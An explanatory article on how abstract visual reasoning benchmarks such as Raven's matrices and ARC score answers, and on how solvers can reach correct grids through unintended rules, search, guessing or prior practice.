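# Correct answers and explanations in the evaluation of abstract visual reasoning

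## Grid puzzles, how they are scored, and what a correct answer is taken to show

Abstract visual reasoning is the ability to work out a rule from a few pictures or patterns and apply it to a new case. Psychologists have used puzzles to test this ability in people since the 1930s, partly because the puzzles require little language or schooling, and AI researchers now use them to test machines. The examiner normally marks the solver's final answer as correct if it matches a stored one. A match doesn't show how the solver reached the answer, which matters because models often state a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend.

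Raven's Progressive Matrices and Bongard problems are two of the three families of puzzle that dominate the field. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test, show a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing. The figures change in a regular way along the rows and columns (for example, the number of dots goes up by one), and the solver picks the missing figure from a short list, often of eight. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred Bongard problems in 1967. Each shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state what all the left-hand pictures share and all the right-hand ones lack. The answer is the rule itself, so somebody has to judge the wording. Later versions for machines often ask only which side a new picture belongs on, which a program can mark.

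The third family is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 grid puzzles. Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test for both people and machines. Each puzzle includes a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, which are solved pairs of input and output grids. The solver must then produce the output grid for a new input. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, and grids range from 1 to 30 cells in height and width. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC contest, the corpus was later renamed ARC-AGI to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the static grids with small interactive games.

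### A small puzzle, worked through

Here is an ARC-style puzzle with two demonstrations, with inputs on the left and outputs on the right. The digit 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

```
Demonstration 1

0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   ->   0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Demonstration 2

3 3 3 3 0 0 0 0        3 3 3 3 0 0 0 0
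3 0 0 3 0 3 3 0   ->   3 4 4 3 0 3 3 0
3 3 3 3 0 3 0 0        3 3 3 3 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 3 3 0        0 0 0 0 0 3 3 0
```

In both pairs, the output is the same size as the input and only some black cells change. After the first pair, "turn the middle cell yellow" is as plausible as any other rule. The second pair rules that out because its yellow cells are off to one side. It also contains a C-shaped green figure whose black notch stays black, although green touches the notch on three sides. The black cells that change are those completely enclosed by green, so the rule is to fill every closed green outline with yellow. This is the intended rule, meaning the transformation the designer had in mind, stated in the concepts the designer wanted to test (here, inside and outside).

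```
Test input             Correct output

0 3 3 3 3 0 0          0 3 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 0 0 3 0 0          0 3 4 4 3 0 0
0 3 0 0 3 0 0          0 3 4 4 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 3 0 0          0 3 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0 0
3 0 3 0 0 0 0          3 0 3 0 0 0 0
3 3 3 0 0 0 0          3 3 3 0 0 0 0
```

The large outline encloses four black cells, which turn yellow. The figure at the bottom left is open at the top, so the cells inside it stay black.

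A person would normally see this puzzle as coloured squares, but the underlying grid is an array of symbols that software displays as colours. A language model can receive the array as rows of integers, as printed here, or as an image if it accepts images. The text gives the exact value of each cell, but it is one long string, so two cells that touch vertically in the picture are a whole row apart, and the model has to work out the closed outline from their positions. An image shows the outline as a shape, but the model must then identify exact cells, and miscounting one column makes the answer wrong. The integers also introduce numerical relations that the colours lack, such as 4 (yellow) being one more than 3 (green). A score therefore applies to a model with a particular encoding, not to the model alone.

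### All or nothing

ARC gives no partial credit. Chollet counts a puzzle as solved only if the solver produces exactly the right grid for every test input. The score, called output accuracy, is the fraction of puzzles solved. A solver who also filled the open pocket in the example would get 48 of 49 cells right but score zero on the puzzle.

Luck can explain a correct answer to a Raven's matrix item, where the solver chooses from a set of options, but it is not a serious explanation for a correct ARC grid, which the solver must construct. With eight options, a blind guesser has a one in eight chance of getting a Raven's item right, and a shrewder one can compare the options and eliminate the odd ones without finding the rule. ARC gives no options to compare, and the solver must even decide how large the output grid should be. Someone who already knew that the answer above was seven by seven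 would still have 10<sup>49</sup> ways to fill it.

Solvers usually get more than one attempt. Chollet allowed three per test input to account for slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips in entering the grid; the ARC Prize contests allow two. Researchers write pass@1 for the share of puzzles solved with a single attempt and pass@2 for the share solved by at least one of two. A second attempt doesn't help if the solver repeats its mistake, but if attempts at a puzzle succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, so a 60% chance becomes 84%.

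A second attempt also lets a solver hedge. Chollet sketches a hypothetical ARC solver that searches for programs that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, then submits one answer from each of the three best candidates. The puzzle counts as solved if any of the three answers is right. A correct answer is then weaker evidence that the solver had settled on the right rule than it would be if only one attempt were allowed.

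There are good practical reasons to mark only answers. Chollet points out that benchmarks with stored answers are reproducible, treat every solver alike and are cheap to rerun, whereas human review of a system's behaviour is expensive, subjective and impossible to automate. Yet in the same paper he blames AI's narrowness on a habit of rewarding task performance "while placing no conditions on how the system arrives at this performance". ARC still marks only answers, but it places conditions on which puzzles the solver gets.

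### Why new puzzles

The case for ARC starts with chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a machine would need planning, learning and most other human mental abilities to play chess well, because people use those abilities when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves, and its builders had learned how to make a chess program, not a machine with general ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a task is evidence of general ability in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that apply to many other tasks, whereas a program may have acquired the skill in some other way.

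He names two such ways. Developers can build the knowledge in, as with a chatbot that looks up a prepared reply to each question; then the intelligence on display is the engineer's. Or they can supply practice data without limit. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each, and answers a new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. Given enough data such a table could "solve" any video game, with hardly any power to generalize. Skill is therefore something that a developer can buy, and what deserves measuring is how efficiently a system acquires it. Stripped of its weights and probabilities, the formal definition in the paper comes to this:

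$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that fits the practice cases would fail on future cases because they are different. A system counts as intelligent if it scores well on hard, unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge and little practice, but not if it reaches the same score after unlimited practice.

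No one can compute this quantity for a real system, and ARC is designed only to keep its denominator small. Every evaluation puzzle should be new to both the solver and its developers, who could otherwise work out the solution themselves and program it in. Part of the set stays private for that reason. The solver gets only a handful of demonstrations to practice on for each puzzle. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them and then solve them all.

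The priors need the same control. If a puzzle depended on knowing what a traffic light is, a failure might show only that the solver had never come across one. ARC therefore restricts itself to something close to "core knowledge", the developmental psychologists' term for basic notions that children have very early; *ARC Prize 2024* gives the age as typically before four. Chollet lists four groups:

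- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour form a thing. It persists when noise or another object partly hides it, and it can affect other things by contact.
- **Goals.** Some pairs make most sense as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way round obstacles to a target.
- **Numbers.** Counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities below about ten.
- **Elementary geometry and topology.** Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary, the notion behind the worked example.

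The reasoning is that a person and a machine with roughly equal priors and practice show the same sort of ability when they both solve unfamiliar puzzles.

The argument is strong against memorized answers and hard-coded solutions. It is weaker on how a solver reaches its answer to a single puzzle, because ARC controls what the solver is given but scores only the grid it produces. Chollet acknowledges that he had not established that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and that conceptual overlap among the 1,000 puzzles might allow unintelligent shortcuts. He also calls his claims for a future ARC solver "highly speculative". *The ConceptARC Benchmark (2023)*, which introduced a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, adds that the original corpus does not systematically test whether a solver can generalize the concept behind a puzzle. Solving the green-outline puzzle, for example,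 does not show that someone can solve another puzzle about inside and outside.

### Scores in December 2026

Chollet's remedy for unknown shortcuts was to hold public competitions on the private puzzles, which he expected to reveal any shortcut quickly. In 2019 he knew of no machine-learning method that could make progress on ARC. In December 2024, however, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using very large amounts of computation, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later.

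AI systems took a little longer to score well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* reports a human study in which people with no prior training could solve all of its puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set, at 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial models were already scoring much higher by then, at a higher price. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq got 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for just under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The two scores are hard to compare because a model may have been trained on the public puzzles.

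The results of the 2026 contest, published on 4 December, have closed most of the gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a top score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, by Yi-Chia Chen, and four teams above the contest's 85% target. The contest also limits computing costs to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). Because the test set is private and spending is capped, neither leaked answers nor high spending can easily explain the result. The winning systems are open source, so anyone can read their code, unlike that of most commercial models.

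### Performance, competence and explanations

A test score measures performance, which can differ from competence, the general ability the examiner wants to know about. A learner driver who has practised only the examiner's usual route may drive it perfectly but drive poorly on roads she has never seen, while a good driver with bad nerves may stall at the first junction and fail. Both kinds of gap occur in ARC. A model may infer the rule but get one digit wrong in a grid of 900 cells, in which case its score understates its ability. The score overstates its ability if it produces the right grid by a procedure that would fail on a slightly different input.

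ARC uses new puzzles so that solvers can't rely on memorized answers. Another approach is to ask solvers to explain their answers. For grid puzzles, these explanations come in three kinds.

A stated rule is the rule a solver gives in words as part of its answer, such as "fill closed green outlines with yellow". A reader can compare it directly with the intended rule, but the wording can be vague. For example, "fill in the green shapes" might or might not cover the open pocket.

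A program is a rule written in code. One program for the example starts at the edges of the grid, marks every black cell it can reach by horizontal and vertical steps without crossing green, and turns the remaining black cells yellow. Anyone can test it by running it on the demonstrations or on a hundred new grids. But the code has no term for "inside", so a reader has to think for a moment to see that it finds the black cells enclosed by green.

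A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while it works towards an answer. In a trace for this puzzle, the model might try the middle cell, drop that idea at the second demonstration, identify the C-shaped figure and count rows several times. A trace is longer and messier than a stated rule, and it can contain a rule that differs from the one the model finally gives.

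## How a solver can reach the correct answer without the intended rule

A solver can produce a correct grid using the wrong rule or no rule. In a spurious solution, the solver finds and applies a real pattern that the designer didn't intend. In an unreasoned solution, the solver never infers a rule from the puzzle. It may try thousands of programs until one fits, recall a similar puzzle, or guess.

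A solver with a spurious rule fails predictably, on inputs where its rule and the intended rule give different grids. A solver without a rule fails when none of its programs or memories produces the right answer, or when it guesses wrong. An explanation that honestly states a spurious rule exposes the mistake, but a solver that guessed has no rule to report and would have to invent one afterwards.

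### Clues in the answer choices

The best-known example comes from RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices. People averaged 84% on it, and several neural networks soon did better. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, describe a flaw that makes those scores hard to interpret. The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong option by changing an attribute of the correct figure, so the correct figure was the one that all the others resembled.

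Suppose the eight options for one puzzle are these:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pentagon | medium | black |
| 2 | triangle | medium | grey |
| 3 | pentagon | large | grey |
| 4 | pentagon | medium | white |
| 5 | pentagon | medium | grey |
| 6 | hexagon | medium | grey |
| 7 | pentagon | small | grey |
| 8 | square | medium | grey |

Five of the eight options are pentagons, six are medium and six are grey. Only option 5 has all three majority values, so a solver can identify it as the answer without looking at the matrix. The solution is spurious because it relies on a pattern in how the program made the options. The method would fail if the wrong options were made differently, and it wouldn't help a solver who had to draw the missing figure.

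Neural networks can learn this trick. Odouard and Mitchell cite *Stratified Rule-Aware Network* (2021), by Hu and colleagues, for the finding that networks trained on the answer options alone could exceed 90% accuracy. A network that scored 90% when given the whole puzzle might therefore have learned about progressions along a row, or just to pick the option whose features are most common among the answers.

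Hu and colleagues and Benny and colleagues repaired the set by changing the answer options, producing I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR respectively. One possible repair is to use two shapes, two sizes and two shades in all eight combinations, so that every value appears four times and the vote is tied. Several groups have since reported scores well above 84% on the repaired sets, so networks can do well on these puzzles without the clue in the answer options.

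A network that solves puzzles without comparing the answer options may still lack the intended concepts. Odouard and Mitchell tested two networks, MRNet and SCL, that score each option separately and so could not have found the answer by a vote among the options. On 10,000 ordinary RAVEN puzzles, MRNet got 73% and SCL 89%. On 210 new handmade puzzles about sameness, they got 49% and 62%, and on 80 new puzzles about progression, 44% and 68%. In one puzzle that both networks got wrong, the inner shape of each figure had to match its outer shape. The networks had apparently learned something narrower than "same". However, the researchers only assumed that people would find the new puzzles easy, so greater difficulty may account for part of the drop.

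### Searching through programs

ARC has no answer options to exploit, but in its early years the most successful method was brute-force program search. The first public ARC contest, held in 2020 on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, drew 913 teams. The winner, who competed as icecuber, used this method to solve about 20% of the hidden puzzles. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%.

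The method starts with a library of hand-written grid operations, such as "rotate", "crop to the largest object" or "fill enclosed areas". The search tries each operation, then each sequence of two, then each sequence of three. It runs every candidate on the demonstration inputs and discards those that fail to reproduce the outputs. It then runs the remaining candidates on the test input.

A search with "fill enclosed areas with yellow" in its library would solve the green-outline puzzle in one step, and the program it found would express the intended rule. But the programmer supplied the notion of enclosure, and the search only checked that the operation fit. The solution is not spurious, but it was not reached by reasoning. People also try out familiar operations, though they try only a handful and have some idea of which to try first.

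Brute force fails when the library lacks the necessary operation or when the rule takes too many steps. With *n* operations, there are *n*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences of length *d*. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 sequences of length two, a million of length three and 100 million of length four.

Even so, many of the original puzzles were simple enough to solve by brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that 49% of the hidden puzzles were solved by at least one team in the 2020 contest, and that all of those teams used some form of this method. The report treats 49% as a score that the techniques of 2020 could have reached. That is a little generous, because someone who pooled every team's answers would still have had to choose which three to submit for each puzzle. The best single brute-force entry, in 2024, scored 40%. But the report seems right to conclude that up to half of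 the hidden puzzles did not require the ability that ARC was meant to measure.

Odouard and Mitchell wrote new puzzles to test one such program on concepts from puzzles it had already solved. They used the 2020 runner-up's program, which had scored about 19% on the hidden puzzles, and chose two public puzzles that it answered correctly. In one, the solver must give the colour of the topmost stripe; in the other, it must move every object to a red boundary. With three guesses at each new puzzle, the program solved 4 of 14 about top and bottom and 1 of 12 about boundaries. The samples are tiny, and the researchers offer them only as an illustration, but a person who understood "topmost" would presumably have solved more than 4 of the 14.

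The designers of ARC-AGI-2 set out to make brute force unprofitable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, object that puzzles open to exhaustive search reward computing power and give no signal about general intelligence. Their new puzzles have larger grids with more objects, and most of the other changes lengthen the program that a search would have to find:

- Several rules apply at once and interact. In one puzzle the solver must crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape.
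- Steps depend on earlier steps, so that nobody can place the next object without having placed the ones before it.
- A cue in the grid decides how the rule applies. The colour of a shape's outline, for example, may determine whether shapes are stacked on the left or the right.
- The puzzle defines its own symbols. In one case, rectangles with holes show which colour to give to shapes with the same number of holes. No programmer could have put that particular code in a library beforehand.

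*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, estimates that the average rule takes 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. Icecuber's program scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, or about two puzzles in 120. Chollet and colleagues don't count even those two as a sign of ability, because they regard scores under 5% as noise, probably the result of crude heuristics or "incidental pattern fits".

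The new puzzles were much harder in 2025 for both searching and reasoning systems, so the drop doesn't prove that they are especially hard for brute-force search. Nearly every other system's score fell too, with OpenAI's o3 going from 53% to 3% in the same comparison.

Search has also changed since 2020, because a language model can now write the candidate programs and leave out most of the hopeless ones. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and kept those that did best on the demonstrations. This method scored 43% on a set of semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that the same approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, and concludes that a score now reflects both the method and its computing budget. It is also much harder to tell whether such a system reasons, since the programs the model proposes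 may already reflect a good idea of the rule.

### Several rules that fit the same demonstrations

Every search of this kind keeps the programs that reproduce the demonstrations, but a few demonstrations always fit more than one rule. In the puzzle below, 1 stands for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 7 for orange and 8 for light blue.

```
Demonstration 1

0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
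0 2 2 0 0 0        0 2 2 0 0 0
0 2 2 0 0 0   ->   0 2 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0

Demonstration 2

3 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 8 8 8   ->   0 0 0 8 8 8
0 0 0 8 8 8        0 0 0 8 8 8
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0

Test input         Correct output

4 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 7 7 7        0 0 0 7 7 7
0 0 0 7 7 7        0 0 0 7 7 7
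0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The intended rule is "keep the largest shape". A second rule, "keep the shape with the highest colour number", also fits both demonstrations, because 2 is higher than 1 and 8 is higher than 3. It gives the correct output for the test input as well, where the orange block is the largest shape and has the highest number. This is a correct-unintended rule, one that fits all the demonstrations without using the intended concept. A solver that used it would get full marks on this task, but given a large blue block (1) and a single magenta cell (6), it would wrongly keep the magenta cell.

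A person looking at coloured squares would not think of the second rule. But it is the easier rule for a program that receives rows of integers, because finding the highest number takes fewer operations than measuring every shape. The usual advice is to choose the simplest of the rules that fit equally well, but which rule is simplest depends on the concepts one starts with. A search that prefers short programs could well choose the unintended rule here. Recent language models also produce rules about colour numbers for some ARC-style puzzles.

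Suppose the designer picks colours without regard to size. In a demonstration with two shapes, the larger one then has the higher colour number half the time, so the colour-number rule fits two demonstrations one time in four. The chance that it fits both and also picks the right shape out of three in the test input is one in twelve. But there are many irrelevant rules, such as choosing the leftmost shape, the topmost shape or the shape nearest a corner. With ten such rules, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one fits both demonstrations and gives the correct answer is 58%. A third demonstration reduces this to 35%.

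Real puzzle designers do better than chance at avoiding unintended rules, because they notice when the correct shape is always on the left and move it. They are less likely to notice a coincidence among the integers that encode colours, because they see only the colours. A second test input would help rule out unintended rules, but 68% of the puzzles in the human trials for ARC-AGI-2 had just one.

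The boundary between intended and unintended rules isn't always clear either. "Keep the widest shape" also solves the puzzle above. It uses size, the concept under test, but it could pick a different shape from "keep the largest shape" if the largest were tall and thin. Evaluators have to judge whether to accept it, and an answer key that stores only the grid doesn't record that judgement.

### Practice on ARC puzzles

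A solver may also have seen the test puzzle before, or many like it. Some of this practice is legitimate, since Chollet published 400 of the original puzzles as a training set so that solvers could learn the format and the basic concepts. Contest entrants have gone much further, using collections of up to 400,000 machine-made ARC-like puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a 2025 network with only seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 without the general training that language models get. But *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that this network and similar systems train on ARC's own training puzzles, and so learn the kinds of puzzle in the benchmark.

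AI companies have disclosed less about their general-purpose models. Two cases are on record, and both disclosures are a little untidy.

OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 after being trained partly on ARC. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the training used 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 puzzles. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean many more. OpenAI said it had not trained the publicly released version directly on ARC. That version scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model with less computing time per puzzle, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training. The obvious comparison would have been with a version of the preview without ARC training, which ARC Prize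 had not tested in December 2024.

Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says that the training data came from both the public training set and the public test set. The model scored 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles outside those sets. It scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic says it had no specific training. It may still have had relevant practice, because, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, ARC-AGI-2 took its 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

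The company did not say in either case that it had trained on the puzzles used for the official score. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to retain the data but acknowledges that some could leak anyway. Contest entrants are tested on a fully private set, but each score still gives an entrant a little information about what works on those puzzles. By the end of 2024, organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles.

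The main concern is probably training on many similar puzzles rather than recall of a particular one. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could prepare a model for puzzles that nobody has leaked. The developer asks a model to invent and solve ARC-like puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a new one is likely to closely resemble something in the training data, leaving the model little to work out. The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a model that used ARC's colour names without being told them. This suggests that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but gives little indication of how much the exposure helped, and *ARC Prize 2025* concedes that it can't measure the effect.

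ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing a system's scores on public and semi-private puzzles, and on ARC-AGI-1 it accepts a difference of up to ten percentage points. A model that had memorized the public puzzles would score much higher on the public set, but a model that had practised on a million puzzles of the same general type would do well on both sets and pass the check.

It is also debatable whether broad practice belongs with the other routes. A model that has solved a thousand puzzles about enclosure may recognize the next one and apply exactly the intended rule. Its answer is then unreasoned only in Chollet's sense, because the skill came from practice. Practice is also not sufficient by itself. The best contest score in 2024 was 55.5%, from a team that had trained its model on public ARC puzzles and synthetic data. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet distinguish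 the effect of better reasoning from that of contamination in the largest models' scores.

If practice explains much of a model's score, the model should do worse on unfamiliar types of puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. These results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence because the games require exploration and planning that the grid puzzles don't, and their scoring penalizes a solver for using more moves than a person would.

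### Guessing among a few plausible grids

A solver rarely has to guess every cell at random, because the demonstrations often narrow the possibilities before they reveal the rule. In the largest-shape puzzle, it is clear from the demonstrations that the output keeps one shape and erases the others. The test input has three shapes, so only three outputs are plausible. A solver with two attempts can try two of them and has a two in three chance of being marked correct, without knowing what determines which shape to keep.

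With *m* equally plausible outputs and *k* different attempts, the chance of success is *k*/*m*. Puzzles that ask for a single colour are especially easy to guess. If the grid has four stripes and the answer is the colour of one of them, two attempts succeed half the time, and the three that Chollet originally allowed succeed 75% of the time. Suppose a set of 100 puzzles included ten with four equally plausible outputs each. A solver with two attempts per puzzle would gain five points on average from those ten without understanding any of them. Five points make little difference to a score of 90%, but they exceed the 3% that o3 scored on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

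To test whether ARC-AGI-3 games could be solved by chance, the designers had a program play each game with random moves for up to a million steps. They required that it never get past any level except the first, a tutorial. Grid puzzles have no equivalent test, because what counts as a plausible output depends on how much of the rule the solver has already understood.

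## What stricter tests of answers alone can rule out

The best argument for ignoring explanations is that a solver that guesses, relies on memory or follows an unintended rule should eventually give a wrong answer if the puzzles are new, hidden and varied enough. Answers are also harder to fake than explanations. A model might write "fill closed outlines" because people often say such things about grid puzzles, but it could not produce twenty correct grids that way. In a December 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet took the o3 preview's scores on the semi-private puzzles to show "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

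### How much a run of correct answers proves

Suppose an unintended rule gives the same output as the intended rule with probability *q* on a fresh test input. If the inputs are independent, the unintended rule gives the right output on all *k* of them with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* = 0.5, that probability is 1/2 for one input, 1/8 for three, and about 1/1,000 for ten.

A value of 0.5 is realistic for some puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle in which the only plausible answers have a light-blue line along the top or down the right side. The correct choice depends on the orientation of a coloured shape, but OpenAI's o3 based its choice on whether the grid already contained a light-blue cell. The researchers estimate that such a rule would be right about half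 the time.

Now suppose that 30% of solvers use an unintended rule, while the other 70% use the intended rule and never make a slip. Among the solvers that get all *k* inputs right, the share with the intended rule is

$$P(\text{intended} \mid k \text{ correct}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,q^k}$$

| Chance that the unintended rule is right on each input (*q*) | After 1 correct answer | After 3 | After 10 |
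|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 76% | 87% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With *q* = 0.5, three test inputs are enough for most purposes. With *q* = 0.9, it takes 20 correct answers to reach 95%.

The starting figure of 30% is illustrative and would vary between solvers. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a description of a program-search system for ARC, notes that a larger space of programs allows more accidental fits to the demonstrations. A more powerful search could therefore start with a higher share of unintended rules.

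Solvers with the right rule still make mistakes, which limits how strict a test can usefully be. If such a solver gets one grid in twenty wrong by miscounting, it has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. People make such mistakes too. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes someone who correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. The answer was wrong, but the person had clearly grasped most of the idea.

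Test conditions can also hide a model's ability. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the same games when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history instead of losing the oldest part.

### When more inputs teach nothing

The bottom row of the table describes the serious problem for answer-only tests. In the largest-shape puzzle of the previous section, the largest shape also had the highest colour number in every grid. If the designer added nine test inputs with the same coincidence, a solver using colour numbers would get all ten right, and the examiner still couldn't tell which rule it had used. Likewise, more puzzles from RAVEN's generator, however many, could not have revealed the flaw in its answer options.

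Test inputs for one puzzle are especially likely to share a coincidence because the same person usually makes them all at about the same time. Beger and colleagues found a rule, based on how densely shapes fill their surrounding boxes, that gives the correct answer for every test input in its puzzle. A program can generate any number of new test inputs, but they will reflect whatever habits the programmer built into it.

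In practice, different solvers will probably use different rules. Suppose that 25% of solvers use rules with *q* = 0.5, 5% use rules with *q* = 1, and the rest use the intended rule. A solver who gives three correct answers then has a 90% chance of using the intended rule, and one who gives ten has a 93% chance, but further correct answers cannot raise this above 93.3%.

An unintended rule may have *q* = 1 only because of the inputs the examiner chose. A grid whose largest shape had a low colour number would expose the colour-number rule, but the examiner has to think of including one. Other unintended rules give the intended output on every possible grid. For example, a program that fills whatever it can't reach from the edges always gives the same output as "fill the inside of closed outlines". No answer to that puzzle could distinguish the two, and a defender of answer-only tests can fairly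 ask why anyone should want to. The difference would matter if the solver needed the concept of "inside" for another puzzle, but the examiner could test that with answers too.

Hiding the puzzles prevents a solver from recalling them, but it doesn't remove coincidences that hidden and public puzzles share. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 to weak compositional reasoning, not overfitting, because the organizers had verified the systems on held-out puzzles. That inference seems too quick, since practice on similar puzzles can inflate even held-out scores, as *ARC Prize 2025* points out. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, who individually average 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The weakness also doesn't look fundamental now that Claude Opus 5 scores above 90% on both sets.

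### ConceptARC: ten puzzles for each concept

One remedy is to vary the whole puzzle and not just the test input. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 inputs. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, it must keep the lines with the same orientation. In a third, it must compare the two halves of the grid and copy both only if they match.

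An unintended rule that happens to solve one of these puzzles is unlikely to solve the others, so a solver would need a new one each time. The designers concede that a few puzzles are ambiguous and a few allow shortcuts, such as copying the input unchanged, but they think shortcuts are highly unlikely to solve most of the puzzles for any one concept.

In 2023 they tested people, the two best programs from the 2020 ARC contest, and GPT-4, with three guesses per input:

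| Solver | Average over concepts | Weakest concept | Strongest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% (order) | 97% (clean up) |
| Contest winner | 51% | 23% (copy) | 77% (extend to boundary) |
| Contest runner-up | 28% | 3% (top and bottom, 3D) | 57% (top and bottom, 2D) |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% (extract objects) | 33% (centre) |

These results are more informative than a single ARC score. The two contest programs scored within about two points of each other on the hidden ARC puzzles, but 23 points apart here. The runner-up did fairly well at finding the top or bottom object in a flat grid, but almost never worked out which shape was at the top or bottom of an overlapping stack. It built its solutions from 50 hand-written operations, which probably included something suitable for the flat puzzles but nothing for the stacks.

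However, ConceptARC's design allowed stricter scoring than its 2023 scores used. Those scores count each test input separately, so a solver whose rule works half the time gets half marks. If it had to get all three of a puzzle's inputs right, as in ARC itself, it would get credit for only one puzzle in eight. The human results can't be rescored this way because each participant saw only one of a puzzle's three inputs.

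The human average also depends partly on explanations. The researchers excluded 67 of the 482 participants, 55 of them for giving empty or nonsensical descriptions of their solutions.

### Changing features that should not matter

Writing hundreds of new puzzles by hand is slow. It is faster to take an existing puzzle and change something that the intended rule ignores. For example, if three shapes get random colours, a solver using the colour-number rule will pick the largest shape only one time in three. The examiner only needs to know that the colours are irrelevant, and doesn't have to suspect that particular rule.

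The colours in a puzzle often can't be swapped freely. *TraceViT* (2026), which recolours puzzles to create training data, rules out any recolouring for 80 of 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks and keeps at least one colour unchanged in another 324. For example, a grey line may serve as an axis, or a legend may link particular colours to particular shapes. Automated checks missed some of these cases and wrongly flagged others, so a person still has to understand each puzzle before altering it.

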